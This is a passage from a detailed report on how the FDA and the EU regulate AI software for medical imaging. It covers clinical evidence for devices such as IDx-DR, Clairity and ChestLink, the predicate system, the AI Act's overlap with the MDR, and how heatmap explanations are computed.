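This comparison leaves out the blockages ContaCT missed, for which it would have saved no time. It also measures only the time to the alert, not when the specialist opened the images or when treatment began. FDA acknowledged that the selection of cases might bias the result, but judged an average saving of 51 minutes too large for bias to explain. It relied on published stroke research to link speed to recovery, including an estimate that each minute saved adds 4.2 days of healthy life.

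The argument for a standalone test depends on the software leaving ordinary care unchanged. But FDA's own list of risks includes the possibilities that clinicians could use the alerts to make a diagnosis and that an alert for one patient could delay the reading of another's scan. A hospital might also come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, as radiologists seem to have done with unmarked areas of mammograms. Running the software on stored scans cannot detect any of these effects. FDA relied on performance testing and labelling to control the risks it had listed.

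### A result with no clinician behind it

IDx-DR is software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease. No eye specialist reads the photographs first, so the company had to show that the whole process worked, including the photography.

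Innolitics' *IDx-DR* describes a prospective trial with 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then used a different camera to take wider images of each patient's eyes, and also took a scan that measures retinal swelling. Three expert graders, who did not know the software's results, set the reference standard by majority vote.

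The trial had fixed thresholds of 85.0% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. IDx-DR correctly flagged 173 of 198 patients with the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of 621 without it (89.5%). The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true sensitivity could have been below the threshold. Another 35 patients had no complete grading from the experts, and sensitivity would fall to 80.7% if all of them had the disease.

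About 4% of patients in the trial received no result because their photographs were too poor to use. Of these 38 patients, 10 had the disease, roughly the same share as among everyone else. The labelling therefore includes an instruction to retest or refer such patients at once. In a separate experiment, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras. The software gave the same result every time for 23 of them, and one different result out of ten for the other.

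FDA accepted that IDx-DR would miss about one case in eight. In the trial, the software had detected the disease in every patient above a certain level of severity. Nobody checks individual results by eye, but retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next round of screening gives a second chance to detect a missed case. A company selling a one-time test for a fast-moving disease could not rely on repeat screening to justify its misses.

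### A prediction that no reader can check

Clairity Breast uses an ordinary mammogram to estimate a woman's chance of being diagnosed with breast cancer within five years. Connie Lehman, who led the 2015 study of mammography software in ordinary practice, founded Clairity in 2020, according to AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*.

A reader study is of little use for testing a risk score, because a score can only be right or wrong across a group of people. A radiologist who disagrees with a mark on an image can look at the spot again, but nobody can see from a mammogram that a risk of 2% should have been 4%. The patient's later history does not settle it either, since some women with a 2% risk do develop cancer.

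The company therefore used stored mammograms. Innolitics' *Allix5* describes the test and calls the product by the name on its application. The test set held 77,511 exams from 44,112 patients at five sites that had supplied no training data. Cancer followed within five years of 1,723 exams. The AUC was 0.70, above a goal of 0.64 that the company had based on the performance of traditional risk models.

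AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so a model that doubled everyone's risk would have the same AUC. The study therefore also measured calibration, meaning agreement between predicted and observed risk. The analysts sorted the exams into ten equal groups by score and calculated:

calibration statistic = Σ (average prediction − observed rate)² / variance of the observed rate

The statistic is a sum over the ten groups and would average about 10 for a perfectly calibrated model. To pass, it had to be clearly lower than the value expected from a model that missed by the maximum tolerated amount in every group. For all exams it was 21.7, which passed easily.

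AUC fell to 0.66 when the analysts excluded current cancers, those that a biopsy confirmed within 90 days of a suspicious reading of the same mammogram. This removed 439 exams, about a quarter of all those followed by cancer. Part of the original AUC therefore reflected disease already present on the image.

| Group by score | Predicted, all exams | Observed, all exams | Predicted, without current cancers | Observed, without current cancers |
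|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 0.91% | 0.67% | 0.91% | 0.64% |
| Fifth tenth | 1.99% | 2.54% | 1.99% | 2.34% |
| Ninth tenth | 4.48% | 4.94% | 4.45% | 4.24% |
| Highest tenth | 9.05% | 9.19% | 8.65% | 5.73% |

For women without a current cancer, the software overestimated risk in the highest of the ten risk groups by about half. The calibration statistic rose to 95.3, mostly because of that group, but still passed because the tolerance applied to all ten groups together. FDA argued that the error would rarely change care, since guidelines recommend extra screening or prevention from a risk of 1.7% or 3%, and a score of 6% is well above both. The labelling warns about scores above 5%.

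That is a fair defence of the score as a way to sort patients, but it does not help a woman who is told her risk is 9% when it is nearer 6%. The lower threshold has since become more important. AuntMinnie's *NCCN updates breast cancer screening guidelines* reports that the 2026 edition of a leading American guideline uses an AI-based risk of 1.7% or more as a criterion for increased risk. Around six in ten exams in Clairity's study scored above that level. Predictions near it were fairly accurate. In a group whose predicted risk averaged 1.68%, the observed rate was 1.80% after current cancers were excluded.

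Results also differed between groups of patients. The device passed the formal tests, which included current cancers, for both Black and White patients. Without those cancers, AUC was 0.68 for White patients and 0.63 for Black patients, and the study did not show acceptable calibration for Black patients. According to the summary, the device may have failed in some subgroups because they were small or because the analysts ran so many tests. Small size is a less convincing explanation for Black patients, with 28,761 exams, than for patients with breast implants, with 1,733.

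Clairity did not need a prospective trial, so weaker checking did not always lead to a stronger trial. A prospective trial would have taken at least five years, whereas the outcomes for stored mammograms were already known. IDx-DR also depended on novices taking unfamiliar photographs, while Clairity uses images that clinics already take. FDA (2025) instead requires makers of this type of software to monitor its performance after sale and report it to users, a requirement absent from the special controls in the four earlier decisions. The study showed that Clairity's score predicts cancer to some degree, but it did not test whether women who receive a score do better than women who do not.

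### How one decision shapes the next

Other companies could then use each of these devices as a predicate, as the Federal Register (2020) notes for QuantX's type. Each device's special controls required those companies to run the kinds of tests that the first company had submitted as evidence.

The requirements for devices like ContaCT and QuantX include a standalone test as well as proof of effective triage or better reading. For software that combines detection with diagnosis, the OsteoDetect decision also required the study's readers to match the intended users in training, certification and experience. A company with a retinal product like IDx-DR must test it under the expected conditions of use, measure how much results vary between operators and cameras, and provide a training programme.

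None of these special controls specifies a passing score. The thresholds of 85.0% and 82.5% applied to IDx-DR's trial and do not appear in the rule for later retinal software. A new company knows which tests it must run, but how good its results must be depends largely on the predicate device they are compared with.

Standards can decline over a series of these comparisons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first device has an AUC of 0.90 and that reviewers accept a new device if its AUC is no more than 0.02 below its predicate's. If each of the next five devices uses the one before it as its predicate and is worse by 0.02, the last has an AUC of 0.80. It would pass its own comparison but fail one with the first device. Newer devices may be better than their predicates, and reviewers can refuse a weak comparison, but a rule that compares each device only with its predicate does not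 prevent this decline.

The early clearances in a chain often involve only small changes to the device. Innolitics records a later version of IDx-DR that FDA cleared without new clinical data. The manufacturer tested the software and a revised user interface, and relied on the 2018 trial for evidence of accuracy. Viz.ai renamed ContaCT as Viz LVO, and 510k Database's *K223042 Viz LVO ContaCT* shows that FDA cleared a version in 2022 after 22 days. Old trial results remain informative as long as the algorithm and the way people use it stay much the same, so repeating a whole trial because of a change to a menu would be wasteful.

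One company's test results are much less informative about another company's network. The second company must run its own tests, which limits drift from one predicate to the next, but results from different scans and different panels of experts are hard to compare. Testing both products on the same images would make the results comparable, though a company may have no access to its competitor's software. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed guidance on choosing a predicate, and on when a 510(k) application needs clinical data, as "under construction".

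### What the 2025 draft guidance would add

Each set of special controls applies to only one type of device. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft issued in January, proposes recommendations for all devices that use AI. The draft covers the whole application, from the description of the model and the user interface to risk assessment, monitoring and cybersecurity. It also includes a sample "model card", a short standard description of a model for the public summary.

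Its recommendations on evidence address problems that already appear in the De Novo decisions. One recommendation is data independence, which means keeping test images away from anyone who is still choosing or adjusting the model. QuantX's developers broke this rule when they compared candidate algorithms on their validation data. Choosing the best performer this way can overstate its performance, even if none of the algorithms trained on the test images.

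Applicants should also explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. For OsteoDetect, a fracture counted as real if at least two of three hand surgeons saw it. In the accuracy figures, a two-to-one vote counts the same as a unanimous one, although both software and clinicians probably make most of their mistakes on the divided cases.

In the draft, FDA asks for results by subgroup, so that it can judge whether a device benefits all relevant groups of patients similarly, and for a measure of uncertainty with each result. Clairity's figures for patients with breast implants show why both are necessary. The AUC for this group was 0.73, higher than for the whole study. But only 21 of the group's exams led to a cancer diagnosis, and the confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 0.87, so the model's performance for these patients could be anywhere from poor to very good.

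The draft only makes recommendations, but FDA's order for Clairity, issued less than five months later, requires the maker of every later device of that type to test it on independent data, justify the reference standard and report results by subgroup.

The draft also confirms that an AI device can be substantially equivalent to one without AI if it has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The first device in a chain of predicates may therefore never have been tested as AI.

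FDA put the final guidance on the B-list of its fiscal 2026 plan, behind the agency's main priorities. In April 2026, FDA expected to finish the guidance by the end of the year.

### The petition to let experienced makers skip review

In October 2025, the consultancy Rubrum Advising submitted a petition to FDA for Harrison.ai that would have let a company with one earlier clearance release further products without a new 510(k) application. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* sets out the terms. A triage clearance would count only towards more triage software, while a clearance for detection, diagnosis or a combination of the two would count towards all three. In return, the company would have to follow a plan for studying its products after sale, train users and publish information about the software.

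Under the law on such petitions, an exemption takes effect if FDA does not respond within 180 days, according to Aguilar (2026) in *A provocative attempt at AI deregulation*. The deadline for this request fell in mid-April.

The petition had a serious argument behind it. Each additional finding can require another application, so companies often sell a reduced version of their software in the United States, and American radiologists get help with fewer conditions than their colleagues in Europe. The special controls would have stayed in force, so companies would still have had to run the required tests, but FDA would not have reviewed those tests before sale. The petition also pointed out that FDA had granted partial exemptions in 2018 and could lawfully require studies after sale as a special control.

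The history of mammography software also gives some support to the idea of shifting effort from review before approval to studies afterwards. FDA's review before approval did not reveal a problem that studies of ordinary practice found years later. Putting more of the effort into later studies might have revealed it sooner, provided that somebody made sure the studies took place and acted on the results.

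The petition was weak on monitoring. Manufacturers would have set their own monitoring plans, and Carey reports FDA's objection that the agency would have had no way to evaluate them. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes a similar concern from the American College of Radiology, which warned of "strategically flexible interpretations" and of poor decisions by companies with little regulatory experience.

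FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026 in a 16-page response. It disagreed that one clearance proves a company's competence. FDA said a firm that holds a clearance may have no experience with the processes used to develop the device, for instance if it bought the product, and even a firm that developed its own device might not follow the same process next time. FDA also disputed the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective, because the true diagnosis is often unknown at the time.

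FDA's most concrete evidence was its record of holds over performance testing. These holds had delayed every application it later cleared under one product code, the label it uses for a narrow type of device. A hold doesn't prove that a device was unsafe, since a missing analysis can cause one as easily as a bad result, and all of these products eventually reached the market. A count of the holds that led a company to change its software or narrow its claims would strengthen the finding. Even so, under the proposed exemption nobody outside the company would have examined the tests before sale.

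If QuantX's maker had certified its own study, it could have reported the p-value of 0.041 and left out the 0.055. FDA authorised the product despite weak evidence, but its reviewers published both values, along with the reused cases and the optimistic training material, so others could see the weaknesses.

Harrison.ai argues in its response, *Closing the AI innovation gap*, that the 48 public comments broadly agreed that American patients were losing out. According to Carey, however, most of the comments opposed the petition. FDA suggested that companies discuss their plans with the agency before applying and use predetermined change control plans for future updates.

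## The European Union from 2017: clinical evaluation, notified bodies and the AI Act

Much European software used to reach hospitals without the outside review that Harrison.ai's petition sought to skip in the United States. Under the medical device directive in force from the 1990s, many makers of software that advised doctors put it in Class I, the lowest risk class. They wrote the technical file themselves, signed a declaration that the product met the law, and applied the CE mark.

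*Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices in the USA and Europe (2015–20)* (Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger, 2021) found 124 AI devices on sale in both the USA and Europe. Europe had approved 80 of them first, and the paper suggested that less rigorous evaluation there might be one reason.

### Rule 11 brings in an outside reviewer

Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which the EU adopted in 2017, closed most of this route. It classifies software by the harm that a decision based on its output could cause.

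| Worst effect of a decision based on the output | Class | Notified body needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible decline in health | III | Yes |
| Serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb | Yes |
| Anything less | IIa | Yes |
| Output not used for diagnosis or treatment decisions | I | Usually not |

Any program that gives a radiologist diagnostic information falls in Class IIa or higher. A separate part of the classification rule covers software that monitors the body's functions.

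The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national authorities, reads Rule 11 more narrowly than its literal wording, which would put almost all cancer software in Class III because a missed cancer can kill. The group's 2019 guidance on software classification, MDCG 2019-11, considers both how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software influences the decision. It keeps software that only informs a doctor in Class IIa and puts software that diagnoses a critical condition in Class III.

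The class also affects how closely the notified body examines a product. It reviews the technical file of every Class III product, but for Classes IIa and IIb it audits the company's quality system and reads the files of a sample of products. A start-up with one product can expect the sample to include it. For a large company with dozens of similar products, a certificate may be stronger evidence about the company's procedures than about any particular network.

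### Old products stay on sale until 2028

The MDR took effect on 26 May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the new requirements covered existing devices too, there were very few notified bodies at first, and many manufacturers were not ready. To prevent shortages, the EU extended the transition until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on a device's risk class. By December 2025 there were 51 notified bodies for devices under the MDR.

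The extension also covers software that was in Class I under the old law and needs a notified body for the first time under Rule 11. The manufacturer can keep selling such software until 31 December 2028 if it signed its declaration before 26 May 2021, and applied to a notified body and signed a contract with it by set dates in 2024. For more than seven years after the new law took effect, a hospital could therefore legally buy diagnostic software whose evidence no outside reviewer had finished examining, and the CE mark would look the same as on software whose review was complete.

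Products keep this protection only if their design and purpose do not change significantly. This stops a company from selling what is really a new product on an old certificate, but also discourages it from replacing an outdated network before its new certificate arrives, even if the replacement would be more accurate.

### Three steps of clinical evaluation

When a notified body does review software, the central document is the clinical evaluation. The MDCG's software guidance, MDCG 2020-1, divides the manufacturer's argument into three steps.

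Valid clinical association means that the output corresponds to the patient's condition in a way that clinicians accept or that the manufacturer can demonstrate. Technical performance means that the software produces that output accurately and reliably from its input. Clinical performance means that the output is useful for the stated purpose, for instance by leading to a correct diagnosis.

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is a demanding case for all three. In 2022 it received a CE mark as a Class IIb device that could report some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The software issues a report itself if it is highly confident that an X-ray shows no abnormalities, and sends all others to a radiologist. Oxipit's clinical evaluation is not public, but the guidance indicates what it had to cover.

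For the first step, the company had to connect "no abnormality on this X-ray" with a medical conclusion. Doctors have long relied on normal chest X-rays, so published literature could supply much of the support. But some lung cancers do not show on an X-ray at all, so the claim has to be that the image is normal, not that the patient is healthy.

The second step concerns how the software handles the images a hospital will give it. It should work on X-rays from different machines, and it should reject images that are badly exposed, cut off part of a lung, or show a child when the product is only for adults. A network that does very well on good images can still fail at this, and an autonomous product has no radiologist to notice that an image was unsuitable.

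In the third step, the company had to show how often ChestLink would report an abnormal X-ray as normal. The guidance allows manufacturers to use measures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, and to calculate them from stored images if they can justify doing so. Under the MDR, a correct diagnosis can itself count as a clinical benefit, so manufacturers do not have to prove that patients live longer.

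The guidance also does not require a reader study for software that assists radiologists. FDA's special controls specify the tests for each type of device, whereas in Europe the manufacturer proposes the evidence and the notified body judges whether it is enough. This gives a company with an unusual product more room to design a suitable study, but it also makes the standard depend more on the judgement of the notified body it hires.

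A European manufacturer can rely on clinical data from an equivalent device, somewhat as an American one relies on a predicate. The MDR's test is stricter, requiring that the two devices' software algorithms work similarly and that the manufacturer have adequate access to the other device's data. A start-up would rarely get that access from a competitor.

### How good was the evidence for ChestLink?

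*Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* (Wetsman, 2022) reported Oxipit's claims of 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors in its pilot programmes. Oxipit expected the product to be used mainly in primary care, where most chest X-rays are normal. It planned to introduce the software in stages at each hospital, first on stored images and then under supervision, before letting it issue reports alone.

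A year after certification, an outside study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023), tested ChestLink on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists set the reference standard and judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal. ChestLink referred 1,090 of these to a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It missed one of the 617 patients with a critical abnormality.

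The hospitals' original written reports had identified only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. ChestLink's higher rates can't be compared directly with these, because ChestLink could refer any doubtful image to somebody else, and it did so for 309 of the 429 normal X-rays. A radiologist who called that many normal images abnormal would also miss very little, but would be no use to the hospital. The written reports may also have left out minor changes that didn't affect the patient's care.

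The study supports Oxipit's figure for sensitivity, but how far a doctor can trust one of ChestLink's automatic reports also depends on the share of patients who have something wrong with them. The right-hand column below applies the Danish error rates to a hypothetical clinic where one X-ray in five is abnormal.

| | Danish hospitals | Invented primary care clinic |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,529 | 10,000 |
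| Abnormal | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Abnormal but reported as normal | 10 | 18 |
| Correctly reported as normal | 120 | 2,238 |
| Share of all X-rays reported automatically | 8.5% | 23% |
| Share of automatic reports that are wrong | 7.7% | 0.8% |

In the hospitals, about one automatic report in 13 would have been wrong, and the software would have saved radiologists little work. In the clinic, far fewer automatic reports would be wrong and the software would save much more work, so Oxipit had good reason to aim at primary care. But the calculation depends on abnormalities being as easy to detect there as in a hospital, and they may well be subtler. Testing that would take a study of primary care patients, preferably with enough follow-up to discover what the software had missed.

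In 2020, before this kind of product existed, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America wrote to FDA that they doubted the agency could provide reasonable assurance of safety for autonomous imaging AI without more rigorous testing and surveillance.

Certification did not remove every legal obstacle in Europe either. The CE mark permits the sale of the software, but the EU's radiation safety directive requires a practitioner to take clinical responsibility for each medical exposure to radiation, including evaluating the result. A hospital must therefore still decide who is responsible for a report that no doctor has read, and national rules may affect its options. Vara's certification for breast screening in September 2026 has made this question relevant to far more patients.

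### What outsiders can see

The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and Class III devices, but most imaging software is in Class IIa or IIb. For that software, the clinical evaluation and the notified body's assessment of it normally stay confidential. Anyone can read in FDA's decision summary for QuantX how narrowly its main study passed, but only Oxipit, its notified body and the authorities can read the equivalent documents for ChestLink.

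The EU's device database, EUDAMED, makes it easier to find which products exist and who certified them. Manufacturers have had to register new devices there since 28 May 2026. An entry does not include the study results a hospital would want before buying.

Researchers have therefore used journal articles to estimate how much evidence there is. For *Artificial intelligence in radiology: 100 commercially available products and their scientific evidence* (2021), van Leeuwen and colleagues searched for papers on every CE-marked radiology AI product they could identify in 2020. They found none for 64 of the 100 products. Only 18 had a study of something beyond accuracy, such as doctors' decisions, patients' outcomes or costs.

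The same group repeated the exercise with products on sale in 2023 and published the results as *Artificial intelligence in radiology: 173 commercially available products and their scientific evidence* (Antonissen et al., 2025).

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| CE-marked products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with any peer-reviewed evidence | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence beyond accuracy | 18% | 31% |
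| Papers found | 237 | 639 |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Papers with a prospective design | 19% | 16% |
| Papers using data from several centres | 30% | 41% |

More products now have published evidence, but the types of study have changed less. The falls in independent and prospective studies are small enough to be due to chance, but there was no sign that researchers were moving towards studies of what happens when doctors use the software on patients as they arrive.

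A product without a paper may still have good evidence in its confidential file, since the law does not require publication. One weak paper is enough for a product to count as having evidence. The counts measure how much a hospital can check for itself. In 2023, hospitals had to rely on the assurances of the manufacturer and the notified body for a third of the products.

### What the AI Act adds

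The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a general EU law that places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs a notified body. Because Rule 11 requires one for most imaging software, that software also falls under the AI Act.

The AI Act's rules on data governance go further than the MDR, which has no comparable rule on training data. A manufacturer must document where its training and test images came from, how people labelled them and what gaps or biases they contain. The data must be sufficiently representative of the patients and settings the product is meant for. Under the MDR, a notified body can ask about all this when reviewing performance.

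The software must also log events automatically. If a hospital finds a cancer on an X-ray that ChestLink reported as normal, a good log could help investigators work out what the software did and which other patients the same fault might have affected.

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the manufacturer must state in the instructions. Like FDA's special controls, the Act sets no minimum score. The manufacturer must also manage risks, address cybersecurity, monitor the device after sale, and give users enough information to interpret the output.

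The Act's human oversight requirement does not rule out a product like ChestLink. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid over-relying on it, overrule it and stop it, and the oversight measures must suit the product's risk and autonomy. For most systems, the Act does not require a person to confirm each result. A hospital could plausibly meet the requirement by auditing a sample of automatic reports and switching the software off if errors rose, but the manufacturer and the hospital would have to work out how many reports to audit.

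### One assessment for two laws

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the notified body checks the AI requirements during its ordinary MDR assessment, so the manufacturer does not need a separate one. The MDCG and the EU's AI Board confirmed this in their 2025 joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6. The manufacturer can keep one technical file and sign one declaration covering both laws. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, says the 2026 amendments leave this procedure unchanged.

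The combined assessment gives the notified body powers that matter more than the extra paperwork. The notified body can get access to the training and test data, and it must run adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the manufacturer's. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model. An American company's application to FDA relies mainly on the company's own tests. If notified bodies use their powers, a European reviewer could test directly whether a model stays accurate on images that the manufacturer did not choose.

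That depends on there being enough notified bodies with the right skills. Team-NB warns that they may need a new designation under the AI Act and that the process might not begin until early 2027. They would then have less than two years to obtain it and assess the products. Technical standards are also late. In the MDR's first years, the EU had to keep extending deadlines for much the same reason.

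The EU has already postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices once, by a year, to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises the amending regulation, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026.

A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The MDR's transition similarly gives manufacturers more time if they don't significantly change a product.

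### The dispute over which law should come first

During the negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, manufacturers asked that AI requirements apply to their products only through device law. In March 2026 the European Parliament backed the idea by a large majority, as Medical Device Network reported. The final agreement in May gave this treatment to machinery but not to medical devices.

The argument continues because the Commission had already proposed the same change in its December 2025 reform of device law, COM(2025) 1023, which would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to devices automatically, but only where the Commission adopted a further act applying specific ones.

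MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's association, argues that parallel requirements overlap and that one device law could maintain the same standard of safety. EANM (2026), the European Association of Nuclear Medicine, strongly supports the MDR but calls certification, particularly of software, "overly complex, time-consuming and expensive". It wants more capacity at notified bodies and less burden on small companies and on hospitals that build their own tools.

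Manufacturers have a good case on timing, because a company cannot prepare properly for standards that do not exist or book an assessor that has not yet been designated. Their complaint about double regulation is less persuasive, because the law already provides for a single assessment. The Digital Omnibus also lets the Commission switch off AI Act requirements that duplicate device law, as Taylor Wessing notes. Until the Commission uses that power, companies must work out where two differently worded laws overlap, which is a real burden for a small company.

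TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, is on the other side. In September, as EU health ministers met, it warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against using the device reform to take medical devices out of the AI Act, and asked how politicians could call for AI tests while deleting the AI rules. Some of its members earn money by certifying devices, so it has a commercial interest in more inspection, just as manufacturers have one in less. Some groups without that interest also want to keep the AI Act's safeguards. Health Action International, for example, argues in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that people will take up medical AI only if they trust it to be safe and reliable.

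The two sides may disagree about less than it seems. Team-NB says that manufacturers would have faced the same requirements either way, because under the alternative the EU would have moved them into the MDR's own list of safety requirements. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that Sebastian Fischer of the certifier TÜV SÜD made a similar point about the Commission's proposal.

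That would be true if the transfer were complete and on time, but the proposal guarantees neither. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* notes that the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it adopted later acts on devices. It could do so and still omit some of them. For machinery, by contrast, the Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to write the AI requirements into that sector's rules by 2 August 2028. A similar deadline for medical devices would answer much of the objection and still give manufacturers the single rulebook they want. Without such a deadline, there could be a period when neither law contains a specific rule on training data or logging.

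Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists among the proposed reform's main features looser classification for some devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification, which would change how often outsiders review a device. If an imaging product moved into Class I, its manufacturer would no longer need a notified body, and the product would usually no longer be high-risk under the AI Act.

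The Parliament's public health committee approved its position on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. TÜV-Verband responded the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the committee did not remove the exemptions. Until the full Parliament and the member states agree on a text, imaging software remains under both the MDR and the AI Act, with the AI Act's requirements due in August 2028.

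## Explanations since 2018: what the rules ask for and what studies found

The AI Act's transparency duty, due to apply to imaging software in August 2028, stops short of requiring the software to explain its results. American rules don't require explanations from imaging software either, and many products on sale offer none.

Part of the trouble is that people use "explainable" for three different things.

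| | What it tells the clinician | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location mark | Where the software found something | A box around a suspected fracture | Compare it with where the fracture is |
| Explanation | What led the model to its result | A heatmap of the areas that raised the score | Compare it with how the model behaves |
| Transparency | General facts about the device | The ages of the patients in the test set | Compare it with the study records |

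A location mark is part of the result that detection software produces. FDA's rule for this software, reproduced by FindLaw, defines it as intended to "identify, mark, highlight" parts of an image that may be abnormal. If the ImageChecker marked healthy tissue, the mark was wrong regardless of how its network had produced it.

A heatmap is meant to show which parts of an image influenced the model's score. It can highlight a tumour and still misrepresent how the model reached that score. If the model relied on a label in the corner of the X-ray, an accurate heatmap would highlight the label.

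Academic writers often conflate explanation with transparency. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that regulators increasingly codify expectations of explainability, but their examples are about transparency, documentation and human oversight.

### How to compute a heatmap

Many imaging networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small pattern detectors across the image. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, often hundreds. Each map is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. The rest of the network turns the stack into a score.

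Ablation CAM (short for class activation map) is one of two heatmap methods examined by four FDA researchers, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*. It works by damaging the network on purpose. The program first records the normal score, *S*. It then sets feature map *k* to zero, runs the rest of the network again and records the new score, *S*(*k*). After doing this for every map, it calculates:

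weight of map *k* = (*S* − *S*(*k*)) / *S*

heat at a point = Σ (weight of map *k* × strength of map *k* at that point), with negative totals set to zero

Here is a made-up network with only three feature maps, each divided into four quarters. Its normal score is 0.80.

| Feature map (invented) | Score without it | Weight | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
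| 1 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.88 | −0.10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Heat | | | 0.20 | 2.90 | 0 | 0.75 |

The program stretches this grid to the size of the image and colours it in, so the upper right would be highlighted. A radiologist can conclude that the patterns that raised the score were strongest there, but not what those patterns were. They could be the edge of a tumour, a surgical clip or a letter that the radiographer placed on the film.

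Other methods define importance differently. Grad-CAM calculates how the score would respond to a tiny change in each feature map, without removing any. Eigen CAM, the second method that the FDA researchers examined, extracts the dominant pattern across all the maps, regardless of which ones affect the score. The methods can therefore produce different pictures for the same image and the same result.

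### In the United States, explaining does not exempt imaging software

American law does reward software that lets clinicians check its advice. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed some decision software from the definition of a medical device, so its makers need no permission from FDA. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions:

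- The software must not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or sensor.
- It must work with medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It must support a health professional's decision, not a patient's.
- It must let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Imaging software fails the first condition, and that alone makes it a device, even if it comes with a perfect explanation of every score.

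In one of FDA's examples, a program takes a radiologist's own findings and drafts a summary with a suggested diagnosis, which the radiologist then revises. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this program. If the same program analyses the image to produce the findings, it stays under FDA's oversight.

For the fourth condition, FDA treats the "basis" for a recommendation mostly as a matter of transparency rather than explanation. The agency recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, what data they used and what their clinical studies found. A clinician can then judge whether the patients in those studies resemble their own. FDA also wants the software to show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted data. The agency mentions the algorithm's logic only as something the general summary could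 include. The recommendations apply however complex the software is, so FDA does not rule out neural networks whose inner workings nobody can follow.

FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions meets the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. In FDA's March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials linked this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion. They said a clinician may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because no prompt came. Radiologists who overlooked unmarked cancers on mammograms seem to have made the second kind of error.

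In 2024, FDA and the Canadian and British regulators agreed on nonbinding principles for machine learning software that does count as a device. FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* uses "logic" for information about how a device reached a result, and "explainability" for how far that logic can be put in terms a person understands. The regulators treat both as parts of transparency. They call it good practice to share a device's intended use, performance, known biases and gaps in its data, and to share its logic when that is "available and easily understood".

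### In Europe, the right to an explanation mostly passes devices by

The AI Act's requirement on explanations is binding but conditional. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must warn of foreseeable circumstances that could reduce the system's accuracy or create risks. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A manufacturer whose product has no such ability could reasonably argue that it has nothing to describe, as long as users can interpret the result in some other way.

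The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, but it does not require any particular tool. A persuasive heatmap might encourage the over-reliance the article warns against.

The Commission may narrow these duties before they apply to devices. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives 2 August 2027 as the Commission's deadline for limiting requirements that duplicate device law.

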